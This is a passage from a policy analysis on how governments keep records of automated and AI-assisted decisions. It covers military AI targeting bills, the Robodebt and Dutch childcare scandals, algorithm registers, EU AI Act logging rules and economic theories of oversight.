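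### Bills that would require records

Several Democratic members of Congress introduced bills on autonomous weapons and military AI in the spring and early summer of 2026. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act (U.S. Senate, 2026), would require "records of target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions", detailed enough to check after an attack whether troops had followed the rules. In the Minab case, such records might have included the old label on the site, the reason the software ranked it as a target, and what the officer did with the recommendation.

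The record-keeping rule in Schiff's HALO Act would apply to more systems than its approval rule. Like Directive 3000.09, the bill would exempt semi-autonomous weapons from senior review, but it would still require the military to keep records for those that use AI to recommend or prioritise targets.

It is less clear whether the rule would cover Maven. The bill's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that point out possible targets to an operator, which fairly describes Maven. But the definition begins with "a weapon system", and the Pentagon could argue that planning software is not a weapon. Naming decision-support software in the bill would remove the doubt.

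The bill would also make a "designated commander" accountable for each attack or class of attacks, however much AI contributed to choosing the target. It defines that person as the highest-ranking officer with authority over the system. In a drone unit, this could be someone closely involved in the attack, but for software that every regional command uses, it could be an officer who never saw the target. Records of what the operators did would then matter more than the commander's name.

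The Senate Armed Services Committee took a similar approach in its version of the fiscal 2027 defence act, which it finished drafting on 10 June. The Republican majority accepted the text, which mostly follows a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons and also draws on one by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelly aimed to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

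The committee's text would write the directive's review process into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer change it alone. The Arms Control Association reports that the text would require records of target selection data and logic, but the Association's summary does not mention records of what operators did. If the text omits those records, the gap would be serious, because the lawmakers asked whether a person had verified the target, and data and logic describe only the software's part in the decision.

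The text would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This would be the closest thing to a count of mistakes, but it might omit a case like Minab. If Maven recommended a site because a military database listed it as an enemy base, the software arguably worked as intended.

| Record | Status on 8 December 2026 | What it could show about a strike like Minab |
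|---|---|---|
| Yearly list of autonomous weapons | Required by law | Nothing, because Maven is not an autonomous weapon |
| Notice of a waiver | Required by law | Nothing, for the same reason |
| Repository of failures and near misses | Proposed in the Senate committee's bill | That it happened, if the Pentagon called it a system failure |
| Target data and logic | Proposed in the Senate committee's bill | Why the software recommended the site, if the rule covers Maven |
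| Target data, decision logic and operator actions | Proposed in the HALO Act | The same, and what the operators did about it |

None of the proposals had become law by 8 December. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's had only reached committee. The same month, the Center for American Progress urged Congress to put safeguards for military AI into the final act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026). The text of that act, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is dated 8 December.

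### Secrecy, speed and burden

Secrecy is a strong reason not to publish target records but a weaker reason not to keep them. Published records could reveal how the United States gathers intelligence and what its software misses, which might help an enemy hide its equipment. The HALO Act would let department auditors with the right security clearance examine a system's technology and data sources. Congressional committees already handle classified material, so they could receive totals without publishing them. The senators who wrote about Minab asked for two versions of the investigation for much the same reason.

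The objection about speed is stronger for some weapons than for others. A ship's crew has seconds to respond to an incoming missile and cannot stop to write down its reasons. The directive exempts certain human-supervised defensive systems from senior review, partly because they must act so fast. Even then, the weapon can log what its sensors detected and when it fired, and the crew can add an explanation afterwards.

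Planned strikes allow more time. Staff already use Maven to build target lists, so it could presumably save each recommendation and the officer's response without slowing anyone down. Writing down reasons would take longer. If an officer spent five minutes on each of 1,000 targets, the notes would take about 83 hours, or roughly ten people working an eight-hour shift. That time would matter on the first day of a war, though it is small for an operation of that size. Officers in a hurry might also paste the same sentence into every entry.

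Finding people to read the records may be harder than making them. The Senate committee's bill would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that these systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. The department has also cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, according to Erfan. If nobody has time to read the logs, the military will probably open them only after a disaster, as it did with the 2019 note about the school.

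## Do other governments keep account of automated decisions?

Other governments mostly list their systems, as the United States does. Canada also tells departments to document the decisions those systems make, and the European Union will require automatic logs from December 2027. None of these schemes requires an agency to publish how many of its decisions were wrong. In Australia and the Netherlands, wrong decisions did enormous harm in welfare programmes that were publicly known and had approved budgets.

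### Australia's Robodebt

Many Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earned in a given fortnight. From 2015 the Department of Human Services looked for past overpayments by dividing a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights. If the average was higher than the income the person had reported, the department treated the difference as undeclared and demanded money back. The scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year and relied heavily on this "income averaging", according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA.

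A student who earns A$26,000 in six months of work, then claims benefits for six months while earning nothing, averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. The student would look as if they had hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, even though they had reported their income correctly. Averaging works only for people with steady incomes, which people who move on and off benefits seldom have. The department expected recipients to prove it wrong, but some could not answer its letters because of disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

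The scheme raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*, a report that argued for a royal commission. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors.

Evidence about individual decisions in Australia's Robodebt scheme existed early on. The first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, struck down income averaging in numerous cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia. But the tribunal did not publish its first-tier rulings, and the department did not take its losses to the second tier, which did publish. Each ruling therefore corrected one person's debt but left the averaging rule in place. The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it until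 November 2019, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's report. In 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

Only some people appeal, but a few losses should have been enough to stop the scheme, because the tribunal objected to the method and the department had used it on hundreds of thousands of people. The department had a record of every debt, and checking a few hundred of them against payslips would have exposed the problem.

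The royal commission found that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal", as Prime Minister Albanese quoted it in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Class action members received about A$112 million in 2022, and the Federal Court approved another A$475 million on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The two settlements come to A$587 million, or about A$1,300 for each of the roughly 450,000 people in the class action. Adding the A$1.76 billion in forgiven debts reported in The Nightly's *Robodebt scandal* brings the total close to the A$2.4 billion that RNZ (2025) gives for repayment and compensation. The forgiven debts, which people had never owed, make up three quarters of that total.

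### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim an allowance towards the cost of childcare. For years, the tax authority's benefits department made parents return the whole year's allowance, which could be tens of thousands of euros, if they could not document part of the cost or had not paid a small share of it. From 2013 the department also used a model that scored claims for risk, to choose which ones staff should examine. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found the department's use of nationality data unlawful and discriminatory. Officials treated many families as fraudsters over missing paperwork or small arrears.

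Early official estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and the government has since recognised roughly 40,000. Each is entitled to at least €30,000, so the basic payments come to about €1.2 billion. The whole redress operation, including further damages and debts, will cost several times as much. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Here too, people inside and outside the agency had examined individual cases. In March 2017 a legal adviser at the tax authority wrote in an internal memo that the authority had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. That August the National Ombudsman reported on 232 families whose allowance the department had stopped, and concluded that its approach was disproportionately harsh. The department did not change course until 2019.

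The courts helped Dutch parents less than the tribunal helped Australian welfare recipients. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Until then, if the department had measured its errors by the appeals it lost, it would have looked very accurate, because the court was applying the same flawed rule.

Neither case involved modern AI. Robodebt's central step was a division by 26. The Dutch model was a statistical risk score, far simpler than the language models that governments now buy, and the rule that did most of the financial damage needed no software. The cases still matter for AI because an agency can lose track of its mistakes whether a formula or a language model produces them. A definition can also leave out a harmful system. OMB's rules for the US inventory exclude software that only follows rules people wrote, so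 an agency would not have to list Robodebt, though it would probably have to list the Dutch score.

### Registers in Britain and the Netherlands

Governments have often responded to scandals like these by creating public registers of algorithms. GPAI's *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2024), a review for an international partnership on AI, lists registers run by national and city governments, universities and civil society groups. It sorts the information they publish by the stage of a system's life, from design to use.

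Britain had its own scandal in 2020, when an algorithm that estimated grades for cancelled school exams favoured pupils at private schools. In November 2021 the government published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing such tools. Using it became mandatory for central government in 2025, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI site. By the end of that year the government had published records of all the tools covered by the standard that departments had identified by March, as it had promised. The register had 125 records by April 2026.

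That promise did not cover the public bodies attached to departments, and a department that overlooked a tool would not have broken it. The article is also not neutral, because it promotes the work of an expert centre that partners with the British government to review the standard.

Each British record has a plain-language tier for the public and a detailed tier for experts, according to Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. The detailed tier goes beyond the US inventory by including a field for how often and on what scale staff use the tool, where a department can give a number of decisions. Other fields cover human review and appeals, but a department can fill them in by describing its procedures, without saying how often staff rejected the tool's output or how many people won an appeal.

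The British standard might also miss a scheme like Robodebt. The UK government's *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* describes an algorithmic tool as one that uses "complex algorithms", and averaging is a simple calculation.

The Dutch register, launched in 2022, is broader and much larger. It had 1,450 descriptions from 513 affiliated organisations on 5 June 2026, up from 675 at the start of 2025, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). The register includes simple decision trees, such as one that helps the health inspectorate decide which new care providers to look at first. Its entry gives the tool's purpose, status and type of impact assessment. These fields don't show how many providers the inspectorate has ranked, or whether inspectors found problems at the ones ranked highest.

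Many organisations have joined the register without publishing anything. *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico algoritmes*, an article on the trade news site Gemeente.nu, reports that most municipalities publish no high-risk algorithms. Andries Kok, a director at the association of Dutch municipalities, told the site that many were still doing nothing, although he opposed a legal duty to register. The Dutch parliament was worried about slow progress and asked for a study of such a duty, and the Dutch government (2025) replied that September.

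The Dutch tax authority has 84 algorithms that the government classes as impactful, and had published 35 of them when the finance ministry wrote to parliament in 2025. According to the Dutch government, the ministry planned to finish registering algorithms at the tax authority and the customs service that year. The benefits agency, which runs the childcare allowance and was at the centre of the scandal, would follow in 2026, four years after the register opened.

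### Canada's duty to document decisions

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making dates from 2019, before the British standard, the Dutch register and the EU AI Act. It applies to systems that departments have developed or bought since April 2020, and it covers both partial and full automation. A system counts even if it only gives an officer a score or a summary, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Pilots also count if they affect real clients. The invented US agency's claims tool would plainly be covered, whether or not it was a principal basis for the denials.

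The directive still has wide gaps. It does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, the armed forces or national security systems. It also excludes systems that only automate calculations or apply straightforward legal criteria. A Canadian scheme like Robodebt would probably have come under the directive, because averaging replaced a judgement about what a person earned each fortnight, but a department might have argued that the system was only doing arithmetic.

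In Canada, a government department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using an automated decision system. The assessment rates the system's likely effects from I to IV, and at levels III and IV a person must make the final decision. The version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* that applied until June 2025 also required departments to document their systems' decisions, to support monitoring and public reporting, and to publish information on each system's "effectiveness and efficiency" in meeting the programme's objectives. Amendments that June strengthened testing, monitoring and senior officials' accountability, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

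On paper, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* comes close to decision-level accounting, since records of single decisions are supposed to feed a public report. But the reporting requirement is vague. A department could presumably comply by showing that a tool halved its processing time, without mentioning errors. Guidance on what to report was still "upcoming" in a September 2025 copy of the directive, more than six years after it began.

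In November 2025 Canada launched a government-wide AI register listing more than 400 systems from 42 institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). Officials assembled this early version from existing material, including impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and access-to-information requests.

Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries. They counted the systems by status, user and supplier, then hand-coded what departments wrote about data, staff and uncertainty. About 39% of the systems were in production and 44% in development. Nearly a quarter of the entries did not specify their data, and few mentioned how staff learned to interpret a system's output or notice its failures. Many described error-prone tasks, such as sorting or summarising documents,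 without mentioning any risk of error.

Das and colleagues also found that 86% of the systems were for internal use, but tools that only officials use can still affect the public. Border officers have one that flags high-risk travellers and goods using 28 banks of personal information. Another picks out employment insurance cases in which a recalculation would change nothing. If it is wrong about a case, the claimant may miss a correction and never find out.

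Das and colleagues conclude that registers like this risk turning accountability into a "performative compliance exercise". Their evidence shows what the register omits, but not how departments behave, and they acknowledge that they did not study the systems in use. A department might train its staff thoroughly but have no field in the register to record it. Their point about design is more convincing, because a form designed around tools will collect facts about tools.

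### Australia after the royal commission

The royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, with a clear way for people to challenge decisions. It also recommended that the government consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. Such an auditor could have compared Robodebt's debts with the tribunal's rulings. When the government announced the larger settlement in September 2025, it claimed "significant progress" on the recommendations, according to the Australian Attorney-General's *Questions without notice*. The claim does not show which of the dozens of recommendations the government had carried out.

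One reform addresses the ignored rulings. In October 2024 a new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one, and its duties include telling ministers about systemic problems that its cases reveal. That could help a government notice a pattern in the cases it loses, if enough people appeal.

Two other measures only describe systems. Since February 2025, Australian agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reported that many were hard to find or uninformative. Agencies can also rewrite the statements, so a project described in ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker* saves successive versions and compares them. A change to privacy law, due to take effect on 10 December 2026, requires organisations to state in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions their software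 makes or helps to make, but not the individual decisions. It applies to simple software as well as AI, so it would cover another scheme like Robodebt.

### The EU AI Act's logs

The European Union's main AI law, the AI Act, has the most detailed record-keeping rules. They apply to "high-risk" AI, which includes systems for deciding on public benefits, hiring, credit and border control. The law defines AI as software that infers how to produce its outputs, so it would probably cover the Dutch risk score but not Robodebt's averaging.

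A supplier can argue that a system on the high-risk list is harmless, for example because it does not materially influence decisions. This exemption resembles the American principal-basis test, but the EU always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people. The Dutch score sorted people by personal characteristics, so its supplier could not have used the exemption.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and check how it runs in daily use. For most systems, the Act doesn't prescribe a format or a set of fields (Help Net Security, *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*). So one benefits agency might log every score with the claim number, while another might log only when the software started and stopped.

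The exception is remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a wanted person out of a crowd. Its logs must include at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. The logs don't have to include the verifier's conclusion. An auditor could count the matches and find out who checked them, but might have to look elsewhere to learn how many were false.

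Organisations that use high-risk AI must keep the logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*, though national law can set a different period. They must also tell people when AI helps to make decisions about them. Six months is short for a dispute about benefits. Robodebt reached back about five years, and both scandals went on for years before a court ruling stopped them. An agency that deleted its logs after six months would have had no logs left to re-examine. Keeping logs for longer also creates a privacy risk, because they may contain sensitive personal data.

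### Registration, explanation and the new dates

Suppliers must register most high-risk systems in an EU database, and public authorities must register their use of them. An authority's entry includes summaries of its impact assessments, but no count of decisions. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a non-public section. Suppliers must also register systems they judged not to be high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, keeps that duty but no longer requires a summary of the supplier's reasons. Regulators can still request the full assessment, so the change affects them less than the public.

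Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person ask an organisation to explain a decision it based on the output of a high-risk AI system, if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful. The organisation must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. A claimant could learn from this that an examiner relied on a score, which a claimant in the United States may never find out. The explanations provide evidence about individual decisions, but only when someone asks, and the Act does not require anyone to collect them.

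The July amendment postponed many of these rules. The rules for AI in products such as medical devices, which were already due a year after the others, moved from August 2027 to August 2028, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

| Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Automatic logs, six-month storage and telling people about AI, for listed uses such as benefits and hiring | 2 December 2027 |
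| The same duties, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| The same duties, for older systems that public authorities use | 2 August 2030 |
| Registration, and the right to an explanation | Formally since 2 August 2026 |

The protections in the last row are weaker than they appear. The amendment left the dates for registration and the right to an explanation unchanged, but it postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Until December 2027 an organisation can argue that it has no high-risk systems yet, so a person who asks for an explanation now may well not get one.

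Older systems have even longer to comply. If a Dutch municipality starts using a benefits tool in November 2027, it can run the tool without the required logs until August 2030, as long as the supplier doesn't significantly change the design. Under the same conditions, a bank with a credit-scoring system has no final deadline. Suppliers can also keep selling unchanged copies of older systems to new customers.

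EU lawmakers justified the delay by pointing out that the technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. That is a reasonable case for postponing accuracy requirements, which are hard to meet without an agreed way to measure accuracy. The case for postponing logging is weaker, because a supplier can save each output with a time and a case number without a standard.

### Does anyone publish totals?

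| Scheme | What it lists | Does it require records of single decisions? | Does it require published totals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK standard | Algorithmic tools | No | No error totals, though a field asks about scale of use |
| Dutch register | Algorithms, including simple rules | No | No |
| Canada's directive | Systems, through impact assessments | Yes | Effectiveness, with no set figures |
| Canada's register | AI systems | No | No |
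| Australia's statements | Each agency's AI use in general | No | No |
| EU AI Act | High-risk systems | Yes, as logs from December 2027 | No |

An agency may publish such figures voluntarily, and a British record can include the number of decisions made each year. But departments describe scale in their own words, so adding up the 125 records would not give a reliable total.

The EU comes closest to giving an outside body access to the records needed to count errors in automated decisions. The amended AI Act lets authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain the documentation they need through the national AI regulator, which can request it from the organisation using the system. If that includes logs, an equality body could draw a sample of benefit denials and have caseworkers re-examine them. It would need to get the logs quickly, since organisations generally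 have to keep them for only six months.

Suppliers must also monitor how their high-risk systems perform after sale. The Commission was going to write a binding template for their monitoring plans, which might have made their error reports comparable. The July amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2027, because lawmakers wanted to let each supplier fit the monitoring to its own organisation. As a result, two suppliers of benefits software may measure mistakes so differently that nobody can compare their results.

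## Why is money easier to account for than decisions?

Governments with different laws and software all track their spending better than they track how often automated decisions are wrong, so the cause is probably more general than one badly designed form. Lawyers, economists and political scientists have offered several explanations of why overseers see some things and miss others. Most wrote long before agencies bought chatbots, and some of their explanations fit AI better than others.

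### Overspending is against the law

The US Constitution forbids taking money out of the Treasury without an appropriation. The Antideficiency Act, a group of statutes that began in 1870, applies this rule to individual officials. According to the Congressional Research Service, they may not commit the government to spending that exceeds what Congress has provided, that Congress has not yet funded, or that is for a purpose Congress has ruled out. Officials who break the rule can lose their jobs, and those who break it wilfully can go to prison for up to two years. Their agency must report the violation to the president, Congress and GAO.

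GAO's *Fiscal Year 2025 Antideficiency Act Reports Compilation* (2026) summarises nine such reports, without auditing them. The smallest came from the National Science Foundation, which spent $38,666.73 on equipment for its director's office without first telling Congress, although the law required notice for anything above $5,000. The largest came from the Export-Import Bank, whose board approved a loan for a gas project in Mozambique a few days before the fiscal year it had planned for, committing $4.884 billion more than OMB had released.

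No comparable statute makes it an offence to wrongly deny 3,800 benefit claims, or requires an agency to report each wrongful denial. A person who loses a benefit can appeal and may eventually go to court, where a judge can set aside the decision as "arbitrary and capricious". But judges rule only on the cases that people bring. An agency can lose repeatedly and keep using the same method, as Australia's welfare agency did with Robodebt.

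The financial rules work less well in practice than on paper. The Labor Department took until October 2024 to report a violation from September 2017. Starting in fiscal 2018, the Agriculture Department committed or spent $951 million without the required OMB approval, and it noticed only in fiscal 2024. But both agencies eventually reported an exact sum to Congress, which no agency has had to do for its AI's mistakes.

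The law therefore explains a good deal, but Congress wrote it and could have written one about decisions too. Congress passed the 1870 act because agencies were spending a whole year's money in a few months and then asking for more. It usually gave them the money, since the government's work would otherwise have stopped, and this weakened Congress's power over the budget. When an agency wrongly denies a claim, the loss falls on the claimant, who doesn't write the laws.

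Congress has also protected itself against underspending. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits the executive's power to withhold money that Congress has appropriated, and GAO investigates suspected breaches. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Latest Round of Impoundment Decisions Shows the Importance of the GAO* describes a recent investigation into the Energy Department's suspension of energy grants for schools.

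### Money has to add up

An overseer can check spending by comparing two numbers. The computer system that the Army National Guard used to monitor bonus payments was down for much of fiscal 2021 and 2022. Local units committed $60 million too much in the first year and $42 million too much in the second, according to GAO. Each overrun was less than 1% of the money available, but the Guard could still measure it without a working system, presumably because it could compare its commitments with a fixed appropriation.

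GAO caught a discrepancy at the Energy Department in much the same way. The department's budget documents listed "enacted" amounts for fiscal 2025 that differed from what Congress had appropriated by hundreds of millions of dollars across six offices. E&E News ran the headline *DOE spent money not appropriated by Congress*, but GAO said only that the department should report a violation to the extent that it had overspent. Auditors can use a mismatch to decide where to look, but somebody still has to find out what happened.

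Decisions are harder to add up than money because they have no common unit. One wrong denial may cost a claimant $40 and another may make a claimant lose their home, but each counts as one decision. The total also depends on what an agency chooses to count as a decision.

But the difference is smaller than it seems, because decisions can be counted too. If the invented benefits agency receives 800,000 claims, its staff can check that the approved, denied and pending claims add up to 800,000. That would reveal lost claims, but not wrong denials, which leave the total unchanged.

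Payments have the same weakness. If an agency pays the wrong person, its books still balance, and finding the mistake means checking the payment against the programme's rules, just as one would check a denial. Agencies do this checking for payments, at least roughly. GAO reports that their estimates of improper payments came to $186 billion in fiscal 2025, although some programmes gave no estimate. The total rose by $24 billion that year, largely because programmes that had not reported in 2024 now did, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Federal government made $186B in improper payments last fiscal year* (2026). The total therefore depends partly on which programmes report. GAO also found that weaknesses made the government's financial controls ineffective that year.

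Congress knows how much an agency spent because spending can be added up. That doesn't explain why Congress knows more about wrong payments than about wrong denials, since an auditor has to re-examine the claim to find either error.

### Work that managers cannot see

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that agencies differ in whether anyone can observe their outputs, meaning what staff do from day to day, and their outcomes, meaning the effects of that work on the world. These two differences give four types of agency. Tavich (2017), in *Social sector productivity*, applied the types to the tasks of New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development.

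| Type of work | Can managers observe the outputs? | Can they observe the outcomes? | Example from the ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Paying income support to older people |
| Procedural | Yes | No | Policy advice |
| Craft | No | Yes | Helping people off benefits and into work |
| Coping | No | No | Social work to protect children |

By this reasoning, benefit claims should be among the easiest government work to account for, but Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal both concerned benefits. The errors may have come from fraud prevention. Tavich notes that this is part of paying income support but requires more discretion from officials, so it is harder to observe and may not belong in the production category. The invented agency's tool, which looks for ineligible claims, does this sort of work. Wilson himself advised using the categories "with caution".

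Even so, an examiner can usually settle whether a particular claimant was eligible by going back to the file. Wilson's explanation is more convincing for tools like the FBI software that sorts reported threats by urgency. If agents leave a low-ranked tip unread and nothing happens, nobody learns whether the tip was worthless or the FBI was lucky.

Software also makes some work easier to observe than it was in 1989. A manager could never see how an examiner weighed a file, but a tool can log every score and every click that follows it. If the main obstacle were that work is hard to observe, agencies that adopted AI should by now know more about their decisions than before.

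In *Revisiting James Q. Wilson's Bureaucracy*, Resh and Cho (2019) gave Wilson's categories a firmer empirical basis. They coded more than 20,000 objectives that federal agencies set themselves between 2000 and 2012, according to whether an agency could achieve each one by its own work or depended on outside factors. As Wilson expected, politicisation lowered performance in agencies with observable outcomes. This suggests the distinction matters for how agencies run, but Resh and Cho did not test whether overseers keep worse records of agencies whose results are hard to see.

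In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that organisations reshape themselves so that auditors have something to check. According to a case study for REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, one result was that value-for-money audits, which were supposed to examine whether policies worked, tended to examine costs and measurable outputs. The US inventory fits this pattern well, since it includes a question on whether an agency monitors a high-impact system but none on what the monitoring found.

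Power's argument is also a reason to be cautious about remedies. In a later paper, *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power says the audit trail shapes the habits of the people who produce it. Examiners who know that an auditor will count their clicks may open every file for a few seconds. But the improper-payment estimates are a counterexample to any strong version of Power's argument, because there the government checks whether the payments were right as well as whether the books balance.

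### What happens when only one task is measured

Economists have explained more precisely why people neglect what nobody measures. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled a worker who divides effort between two tasks. Their example was a home contractor who can work promptly or carefully, when the customer can measure only promptness. The same model applies to a claims examiner.

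Suppose the examiner spends t₁ hours a week checking whether the tool's flags are right and t₂ hours closing claims. The manager can measure only the closing, through an imperfect signal x. Pay is αx + β, where β is a fixed salary and α is the rate of a bonus. The model has two other important assumptions:

- The examiner's personal cost of working is C(t₁ + t₂), so it depends only on the total hours. Up to some point the examiner is content to work without a bonus, and beyond it each extra hour is more tiresome than the last.
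- The value of the work is B(t₁, t₂), and B(0, t₂) = 0. In other words, closing claims is worth nothing if nobody checks them.

In an example with invented numbers, the examiner is content to work 40 hours a week, and the value of the week's work is the square root of t₁ × t₂. With no bonus, the examiner earns the same however the hours are divided, and so is willing to follow the manager's instructions. The best split is 20 hours on each task, which gives a value of 20.

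Then the manager offers $5 for each hour's worth of closed claims. Moving an hour from checking to closing earns the examiner $5 without adding to total hours, so the examiner keeps doing so until no checking is left. If the cost of working T hours is (T − 40)²/2 dollars, the bonus also makes it worth working up to 45 hours. Measured work has risen from 20 hours to 45, and the value of the week's work has fallen from 20 to zero.

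A smaller bonus wouldn't help, because it would change only how long the examiner works. At one cent an hour the examiner would work barely more than 40 hours, but would still spend all of them closing claims. A penalty for closing claims would fail too, because the examiner would then close none. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the best contract in this case is a fixed wage. Economists had usually explained fixed wages by workers' dislike of risk, but this result holds even for a worker who doesn't mind risk.

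The result is so extreme because the examiner finds an hour of one task exactly as tiring as an hour of the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula, which for a worker indifferent to risk comes to:

Best bonus = value of an extra hour of closing − (value of an extra hour of checking × hours of checking it displaces)

If an extra hour of closing is worth $10, an extra hour of checking is worth $15, and each extra hour of closing displaces half an hour of checking, the best bonus is $2.50. If it displaces a full hour, the formula gives minus $5, but an examiner could respond to a negative rate by working slowly, so the sensible bonus would be zero. Sometimes one task makes the other easier, for instance if checking a flag properly also prepares the claim for closing. The displacement is then negative, and the manager should pay a larger bonus than closing alone would justify.

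The model can also apply to a whole agency, with Congress as the manager and the agency as the examiner. Agencies don't earn bonuses, but the model requires only some reward for the measured task, and agencies care about budgets, praise and avoiding critical audits. Federal hiring is a plausible case, because managers have a target for speed but none for how carefully officials read the applications that AI has summarised.

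The paper's supporting evidence comes mainly from business, and none of it shows how a federal agency divides its effort. Electronics firms, for instance, tended to employ their own sales staff instead of independent agents where individual sales were hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a South Carolina teacher who gave pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating.

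The model also assumes that nobody can measure the second task. But an agency can measure wrong denials by paying people to re-examine denials, so the model better explains why the gap persists than how it began. If the model is right, stricter financial reporting alone could make matters worse, because staff would take time from checking decisions to meet the new demands.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving tasks that are easy to measure to one person and tasks that are hard to measure to another, with weaker incentives for the second person. In a benefits agency, that would mean a separate team that only re-examines denials and is paid a fixed salary, with no target for closing claims.

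### Waiting for complaints

Legislators have limited time, and looking for mistakes is a poor use of most of it. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compares two ways of supervising agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems by reading documents, commissioning studies, observing work in the field and holding hearings (examples from MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes). In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets rules that let citizens and interest groups watch the agencies, and steps in when those citizens or groups complain.

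Legislators who routinely inspect agencies will spend much of their time on ones that are doing nothing wrong. Answering complaints directs their attention to problems that voters care about and leaves most of the searching to the people who complain. McCubbins and Schwartz therefore argue that what critics call neglect may be a sensible division of labour.

*Keeping tabs on the executive* (2023) finds that Congress oversees agencies more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. In *Congress in the Administrative State*, Feinstein concludes that oversight significantly affects how agencies behave, although Congress could be better designed for it.

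Complaints are a much less reliable warning of problems when decisions are automated. US agencies no longer have to tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them, so claimants who lose a benefit will probably blame the examiner. If a tool wrongly flags 3,800 people, each of them sees one mistake, and a member of Congress may hear from two or three. Even a claimant who knows about the software can't tell whether it made the same mistake with everybody else. The Minab strike, by contrast, drew a formal inquiry because outsiders could see that missiles had hit a school.

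Someone also has to be there to receive complaints. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security laid off staff at three offices that handle civil rights, immigration services and immigration detention. Migrant Insider's *DHS Mass Layoffs Pass Legal Muster* reports that GAO found the layoffs did not violate the Impoundment Control Act, since the department appeared to still be spending the offices' full appropriations. An auditor can answer that legal question, and confirm that an office's money is being spent properly, without finding out whether anyone is left to read the complaints.

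Notifying people would not solve everything. Australians knew that Robodebt was demanding money from them, and many complained, but the government continued the scheme for years. Cost cannot fully explain the lack of routine audits of decisions either, because Congress already pays GAO to audit the government's accounts every year, whether or not anyone has complained. Congress could ask GAO to examine a sample of AI-assisted denials in the same way.

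### Whose decision was it?

When an official approves a payment, the record usually links a person to a sum. In at least four of the nine Antideficiency Act reports, agencies named the responsible post, such as the budget chief of the Board of Veterans' Appeals. Congress therefore knew where each mistake had happened, though the consequences were mild. A senior National Guard official received a verbal reprimand, and several of the others had already left.

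When an examiner denies a claim with the help of AI, the case file correctly records that the examiner denied it. If the file doesn't also record that a tool had flagged the claim and that the examiner agreed within seconds, an overseer who later looks for the tool's errors will find only errors attributed to the examiner. OPM's hiring memo gives this attribution a legal basis, because an official who independently reviews the AI's work takes over responsibility for the result. When that review is only a formality, the agency's records understate what the software did.

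This explains why figures on AI are missing, but not why figures on mistakes are. An agency could re-examine a sample of all its denials without deciding whether a person or a tool was at fault, then compare the flagged claims with the rest. Agencies already report financial violations without assigning blame when they have to. The Labor Department told Congress that it could not identify anyone responsible for its 2017 violation, but it still reported the full $498,095.

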